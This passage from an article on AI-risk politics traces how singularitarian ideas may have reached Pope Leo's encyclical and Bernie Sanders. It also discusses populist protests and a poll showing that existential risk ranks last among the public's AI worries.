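It is also unclear whether Pope Leo needed the singularitarians. One commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that the AI safety community had brought these ideas into the mainstream. *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, and the Pope and the United Nations might have said the same things anyway once AI had advanced. The films are a poor explanation, because for decades people cited them as a reason to laugh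 at the danger. Recent progress in AI is a better one, and the Church has its own long tradition of writing about technology and human dignity. However, according to Wikipedia's article on *Magnifica Humanitas*, Chris Olah of Anthropic, who spoke at the 2012 Singularity Summit, attended Leo's presentation of the letter. Someone from the singularitarian circle was again nearby when a newcomer took up the subject, though Olah's presence doesn't prove that he influenced the text.

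Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, is politically very far from the libertarian Extropians of the 1990s. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who were campaigning for a halt to advanced AI, at MIRI's offices in Berkeley. Sanders has spent his career attacking unaccountable billionaires, and Transformer suggests that this is why he was the first in Washington to seek the two men out.

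Populists like Sanders could bring far more people to the cause than it has attracted so far. A San Francisco protest against the AI race that March drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for the group Humans First, thinks that large crowds will protest over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, and that these issues stem from the same underlying problem.

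The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement taking on every concern about AI would drop extinction from its demands as soon as it had to bargain. A 2025 poll by Seismic gives some support to this fear, because existential risk came last among people's worries about AI in every demographic group. Many voters would therefore support limits on AI without accepting AI risk, and a politician who wins those limits may never need to mention it.
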